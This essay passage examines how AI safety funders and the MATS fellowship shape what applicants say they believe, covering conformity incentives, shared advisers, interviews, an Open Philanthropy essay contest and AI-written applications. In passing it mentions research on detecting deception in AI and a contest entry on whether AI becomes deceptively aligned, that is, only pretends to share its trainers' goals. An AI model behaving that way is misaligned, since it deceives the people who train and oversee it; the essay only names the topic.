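*The independence paradox in scientific careers* (2024) compares scientists' citations with their mentors' and finds that they most often did better in topics moderately close to the mentor's work. Moving as far as possible from the mentor therefore doesn't seem to be the answer either. In chemistry, about 37% had more impact than their mentors in the mentor's secondary topics but less in the main ones, while only 1% did the reverse. Those who outperformed their mentors stood out in these secondary topics and in new ones of their own.

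A MATS fellow with a moderately close topic might use a mentor's methods for testing deception to study a danger the mentor has neglected. The fellow would need enough fit with the mentor to learn the methods and enough judgment to notice the neglected danger.

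## What selection teaches newcomers to say they believe

A fellow who notices a danger their mentor has neglected still has to decide whether to say so. Applicants have to make a similar decision earlier and with less information, because they can only guess how much disagreement a selector will tolerate.

Omar, the hypothetical applicant from earlier, wanted to study ways of monitoring AI chips but thought that a halt to AI development would fail. If a funder supports a halt, he might leave his doubts out of the application. He might argue for a halt to get the grant, spend a year working with people who want one, and come to believe in it. He might look at the funder's website and decide not to apply. Or he might apply, say what he thinks and get rejected. In each case, the funder ends up with grantees who all seem to support a halt.

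The cause matters because the remedies differ. A funder could promise not to hold disagreement against anyone, which might encourage applicants who hide their views to state them. But the promise won't reach people who have stopped looking at the website, and it won't help if the staff reject dissenters anyway. If Omar changed his mind because he heard better arguments, no remedy is needed.

| What happens | Evidence that would show it | What exists |
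|---|---|---|
| Applicants hide or soften their views | Anonymous answers that differ from the same people's applications | Personal accounts and advice to applicants |
| Applicants come to believe what they wrote | Anonymous surveys before applying and a year or two later, including people who narrowly missed out | Impressions only |
| Dissenters don't apply | A survey of people who could have applied, such as everyone who finished an introductory course | Personal accounts |
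| Selectors reject dissenters | Decisions about applicants who argue equally well for different conclusions | MATS's risk-ranking data, which can't separate dissent from ignorance |

Funders could test the last possibility on themselves. They could write fictional applications that differ only in whether the applicant supports a halt, show each version to half of their evaluators, and compare the scores.

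*Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, by MATS, reports that 569 people, about 26% of applicants for summer 2026, said they had applied before. If MATS asks applicants to rank AI risks every time, it could also check whether their rankings move closer to its reference ordering after a rejection. Applicants might change their rankings this way because they had learned more, been persuaded, or worked out what MATS wanted to hear. An anonymous survey of the same people would help to tell these explanations apart.

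### What conforming might be worth

Streams at MATS ranked 15.1% of the applicants with the highest risk-ranking scores and 3.8% of those with the lowest. Some of this 11.3-percentage-point gap probably reflects knowledge or skill. If stated agreement caused a quarter of it, conforming would raise the chance of being ranked by about 3 percentage points for someone in the lowest group.

The quarter is a made-up figure, and the true share could be zero. But a gain of about 3 points would matter a lot to an applicant with only a 3.8% chance of getting onto a stream's list. It would raise that chance to about 6.6%, an increase of nearly three quarters. About two thirds of the people on those lists received offers, so every 50 people who conformed would get roughly one extra offer between them.

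MATS has a fixed number of places, so those offers would come at the expense of other applicants. If everyone conformed, nobody would gain anything and MATS would no longer learn much from the question.

Even a small reward for matching the reference ordering is tempting, because reordering a list takes a minute and improving a research record can take a year. Applicants don't see the reference ordering, which limits how well they can copy it, but people who have taken the usual courses can presumably guess it better than outsiders. Anyone who has read the evaluation also knows that MATS scored the answers.

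### Six funders and one adviser

An applicant rejected by one funder can try another, but this helps much less if the funders all listen to the same people. Suppose an applicant has a 5% chance with each of six funders. If the funders judge independently, the chance of at least one grant is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. If all six follow the same adviser, they all make the same decision, and the chance is still 5%.

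Applicants get an average of 0.3 grant offers each in both cases. With a single adviser, one in 20 gets six offers and the other 19 get none.

Shared advice also gives applicants more reason to conform. Suppose adopting the adviser's opinions raises the applicant's chance of any funding from 5% to 8%, an increase of more than half. If the six funders instead judge independently, and the applicant adopts one funder's opinions for the same 3-point gain, the chance of at least one grant rises only from about 26% to 29%. If a second funder dislikes those opinions enough to take 3 points off, almost the whole gain disappears, and the applicant might as well say what they think.

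Real funders fall somewhere between these extremes. A former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving roughly estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants. Many of them know each other, and they often ask the same researchers for references, as the Long-Term Future Fund's managers did. Still, six funders may all reject a bad project because each independently saw that it was bad.

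The number of people who judge an application matters more than the number who supply the money. One donor who spread their money among six independent evaluators would give the applicant the 26% chance, while six donors who shared one adviser would give them 5%. The S-Process therefore helps even when most of the money comes from one person, as long as the evaluators think differently. But a donor can still overrule the evaluators by no longer funding an area. Good Ventures once withdrew from a handful of causes that made up less than 5% of its yearly giving, and the grantmakers who advised it apologised to the affected grantees.

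The MATS applicant who got into one of nine streams benefited from having separate judges. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* reports that the Astra fellowship and OpenAI's own safety fellowship had both rejected the applicant before OpenAI's safety team accepted them through MATS. If any one of the other ten selectors had been the only judge, the applicant would have been rejected. But all nine streams came after the same central assessment, so an applicant who failed it would have had no second opinion from MATS.

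Funders have a good reason to compare notes. The 26% also applies to harmful projects, and if someone pitches a dangerous idea to enough independent funders, one of them will probably like it. At least one experienced grantmaker thought that a substantial fraction of the rejected applications they saw, though far from all, would have done more harm than good. Funders could share facts about possible harm without telling each other whether they liked the idea. This would catch some of these projects and leave more room for disagreement about the rest.

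### What grantees and critics describe

Effective altruists have argued about what grantees of Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, would risk by departing from its views. One participant thought an organisation could be 20% to 30% more open about its own priorities without losing all its money, but that the funder would then give it less freedom. Another thought most nonprofit leaders feel insecure about funding, because their next grant may determine whether they can expand or have to fire someone.

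The second participant also described slower effects, in which people start to believe what suits their incentives, organisations get leaders who fit the funding situation, and staff who want something else become frustrated and leave. If this is right, a funder's opinions can spread with hardly anyone lying.

These were impressions of established organisations, not measurements, and some of them conflict. The participants mostly thought Open Philanthropy and its grantees agreed about the importance of catastrophic risk, and one complained that they played it down in public to win allies. Groups that doubted the funder's continued support might play it down further to attract other donors. Adding funders makes people more candid only if some of the new funders welcome views that the existing ones didn't want to hear.

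The former Coefficient Giving grantmaker had expected applicants to try to mislead them, but this was much less of a problem than expected, and most people seemed fairly honest. But grantmakers don't notice when applicants slant their views convincingly. Grantmakers also help applicants improve and retarget their proposals, so some of the shift towards a funder's opinions comes from good advice.

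Oliver Habryka described a more direct form of pressure in a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen, who had just started a software incubator. He said the Survival and Flourishing Fund would permanently ban anyone who did anything that looked remotely like advocating violence, including telling jokes in which a fictional character advocates it. He thought such rules produced "a huge amount of chilling effects". A charity can reasonably refuse to fund calls for violence, but a lifetime ban for a joke would make people careful about much more than violence. Habryka was about to launch a competing system, Lightcone Commons, so he had some interest in finding fault with the existing one.

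He also criticised Coefficient Giving's staff for no longer publishing their ideas as they used to. Applicants can copy a funder's opinions if it explains them in detail, but if it keeps quiet they have to guess, and people with friends at the funder will guess better. Publishing seems preferable, because it lets everyone copy and lets an honest dissenter address the funder's actual reasons.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field in which funders and researchers share offices, friends and sometimes partners, so that "groupthink may be mistaken for truth". Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for his own team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. To show how a few ideas can dominate, the article cites Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who called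 the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability misguided and partly blamed grantmakers for it.

Transformer disclosed in the article that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so at least one grantee felt able to publish criticism of the circle that funds it. But a publication is expected to criticise people, and a newcomer with three months' savings is in a much weaker position to do the same.

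*Doing EA Better*, whose writers chose to remain anonymous, called the effective altruism community "relatively homogenous, hierarchical, and insular". The person who started *Criticism Thread*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, observed that the forum seemed to contain few specific criticisms of Open Philanthropy. People might have kept quiet because they were afraid or satisfied, or because outsiders knew too little about its grants to criticise them.

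There is even less evidence about people who never apply. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to view people worried about existential risk from AI as suspiciously as they would "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Academics who felt this way presumably didn't apply to those people for grants. She now considers AI safety an extremely popular topic among students, so this barrier has probably shrunk.

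Grantmakers can easily mistake missing applicants for missing ideas. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog responded to a complaint about political exclusion by saying that his grantmaking team had spent years looking for right-of-centre policy work on catastrophic AI risk. He said millions of dollars were available, but the team had found only a few opportunities that seemed good enough. This is evidence that the funder wanted such proposals, but even a willing funder would receive few good ones if conservatives assumed they had no chance and took their ideas elsewhere.

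Fellows still have an incentive to agree after they are admitted. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, whose writer had no PhD, formal research experience or first-author papers at top conferences, advises fellows in the same position to work on their project instead of applying for jobs, because a good reference from the mentor is worth far more. A fellow who follows this advice will hesitate to tell the mentor that the project is a mistake.

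### Disagreement made to order

Selectors who reward originality give applicants a different reason to misrepresent themselves. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* advises applicants to choose a topic that others won't. The writer regretted devoting one of their Anthropic essays to natural language autoencoders, because so many people were talking about them at the time.

This is probably good advice for getting in. But a popular topic may be popular because it is important, and the advice gives an applicant who thinks so a reason to write about their second choice. Someone who broadly agrees with a mentor might also invent an objection to avoid sounding like everybody else. Still, the writer makes a fair point that looking beyond the familiar topics helps people find one that excites them.

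Newcomers may also claim to be surer than they are. Someone with six months' experience might think there is a 40% chance that AI control is the best thing to work on, a 35% chance that interpretability is, and a 25% chance that governance is. That uncertainty is sensible for a beginner, but "I am convinced that control is the most urgent problem" is a stronger opening line for an application. If they win a grant with that line, they may spend a year defending a choice they thought was more likely wrong than right.

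A funder can reduce this pressure by making it safe to change direction, as Coefficient Giving did when it let Bryce Cai drop his study plan to take an internship. A selector who wants applicants to be honest about their uncertainty could ask what they would work on if their first choice turned out to be wrong, and give credit for a good answer. Applicants can game a reward for disagreeing with the consensus as easily as one for agreeing with it.

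### What live questions can expose

Some people doubt that applicants can get far by reciting opinions, because somebody usually questions them. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, by an applicant who posts as mic, describes such questioning in the summer 2024 selection. Earlier cohorts had rejected mic, but this time 12 of the 40 mentors offered interviews and five offered places, which mic later learned was unusual.

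Most interviews lasted 15 to 30 minutes. They most often covered how to research a question the mentor planned to study, such as how to detect deception, and mentors often asked follow-up questions to make mic's ideas more concrete. No mentor asked why mic was interested in their stream. Mic had spent too long studying mentors' old papers, some of which were unrelated to what they now wanted to discuss.

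Written answers counted for less than mic had expected. Mic answered 13 mentors' questions and got interviews with only three of them, but received an offer from a mentor whose questions mic hadn't had time to answer. Mentors seemed most interested in two projects on mic's CV that involved testing what AI models can do. On this evidence, a newcomer would gain more from relevant research experience than from professing the right beliefs. But this is one unusually successful applicant's account, and MATS has since centralised much of the process.

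The autumn 2026 applicant had a similar experience. Their 25-minute interview began with a presentation on a paper they had received the day before. The interviewer then brought up their essay, which caught them "a bit flat-footed" because they hadn't reviewed it. Someone who had copied the essay's ideas would have done much worse.

Questions like these test whether an applicant understands an argument, but not whether they believe it. Priya, who supports a halt but can't explain how her work would help bring one about, would soon struggle to answer them. Omar could prepare the case for a halt, defend it well and keep his doubts to himself. The autumn applicant prepared for the presentation by working out what the interviewer wanted and aiming for that, as any sensible candidate would.

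Interviews also come late. According to one of mic's invitations, there were 200 candidates for a single place and nine interviews. At half an hour each, nine interviews take four and a half hours, and 200 would take 100. The mentor therefore had to reject 191 people without an interview, and any dissenters among them could explain their views only in their written applications.

### Paying people to disagree

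Funders can also offer money for challenges to their own opinions. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, March 2023) offered $225,000 for essays that would influence the funder's views on either of two questions. The first was how likely people were to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043, where AGI means roughly AI that can do nearly all economically valuable tasks at or below the cost of human labor. The second was how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control would be if AGI arrived by 2070.

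The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, lists six winners:

| Prize | Winner | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets don't expect such advanced AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outrun efforts to align it |
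| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI has less than a 1% chance of becoming deceptively aligned by default, that is, of only pretending to share its trainers' goals |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Estimates of AI catastrophe should start from how often comparable events have happened |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people is probably existentially safe |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Forecasts of AI risk look different once they properly include uncertainty about each step |

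Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a 2022 tournament on existential risks, which Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI. Open Philanthropy was already funding the institute's other research, so the institute earned extra money by challenging its own funder.

The judges sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. When a reader asked how much the funder had changed its mind, Schukraft replied that he wouldn't describe the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton". He wasn't surprised that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, who had been looking for the best challenges to their own position.

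Open Philanthropy did pay for substantial disagreement. Critics can fairly say that it awarded prizes without changing course, but a good funder wouldn't change course after every good essay. The bigger limitation is that an entrant had only about a 4% chance of winning something, and a winner still had to convince somebody to employ them or fund their next project.

The contest itself also affected what people chose to write. Ted Sanders, who had entered an essay on the first question, noticed that five of the six winners were about risk and wished he had known that the judges would prefer that subject. Zvi Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal of the essay on financial markets but hadn't thought to enter it, which he regretted once that essay won. Another reader worried that people would defer to the winning essays because a prestigious funder had chosen them. A contest that asks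 for challenges attracts them, but a funder might also have to pay for replies to find out which ones succeed.

### When an AI model writes the application

Stated views are weaker evidence than they were, now that a language model can write anyone a good theory of change. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied a similar signal, how well workers tailored their applications for short coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models became common, employers valued tailoring. An improvement of one standard deviation helped a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, when most bids were between $30 and $250. Tailoring took effort, and workers who did it were more likely to complete the job. After language models spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted who would finish the work.

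Using data from before the change, Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written applications carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. AI safety selectors have better evidence than these employers did, including references, tests and interviews, so uninformative applications should harm their selection less. But a funder who makes small grants based on a 250-word proposal is in much the same position as the employers.

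Language models may also make applications more alike. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, studied American research grants, including confidential proposals from two large universities, and compared proposals by the same researcher. Those with more signs of AI writing described projects closer to what the agency had funded the year before. Moving from low to high AI use was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about 5 percentile points for National Science Foundation grants and 4 for National Institutes of Health grants.

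Proposals written with more AI seem to have contained more conventional ideas, not just more uniform prose. When Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021 without changing their content, the measured distinctiveness hardly changed. At NIH, proposals with heavier AI use were also about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded, though the other agency showed no such pattern. These are correlations, and researchers may use AI more often for their safer projects. If the models do cause some of the shift, an applicant could end up sounding like a funder's previous grantees without trying to please anyone.

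Many MATS applicants use AI writing tools. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that the detector Pangram flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants, or 37%. It flagged about half of the answers to the technical governance questions, but only about 7% to 12% of applicants' writing samples.

Pangram seems fairly reliable on text that nobody has edited with AI. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, a university teacher ran it on 278 student responses from before ChatGPT's release, and it classed every one as human. With a sample that small, the true rate of false alarms could still be about 1%, which would wrongly flag about 20 of MATS's applicants. The test also didn't cover people who write their own answers in a second language and have a model correct the grammar.

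Selectors have responded partly by penalising AI text, sometimes without saying so. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI* reports that about 60% of applicants in one hiring process relied on AI-generated text. Human screeners scored these applications lower than an algorithm did, although the formal criteria didn't require it. Their judgment doesn't seem to have helped, because letting the algorithm decide alone raised hiring success by about 11 percentage points, while letting screeners overrule it brought no improvement. The MATS evaluation recommended an explicit policy, such as the ban MATS now has, to deter AI use and treat applicants more fairly. NIH won't treat a proposal as the applicant's original work if AI substantially developed it.

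*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found that as cover letters became less informative, employers on Freelancer gave more weight to workers' past jobs on the platform. If AI safety funders do the same, unknown applicants whose best asset is a good argument will have a harder time getting selected.

Short conversations would be fairer to that applicant, and selectors wouldn't need to call everyone. A 15-minute call with each of MATS's 2,203 summer applicants would take about 550 hours. Calling a random 200 would take 50 hours and would show how often people can explain the views in their applications.
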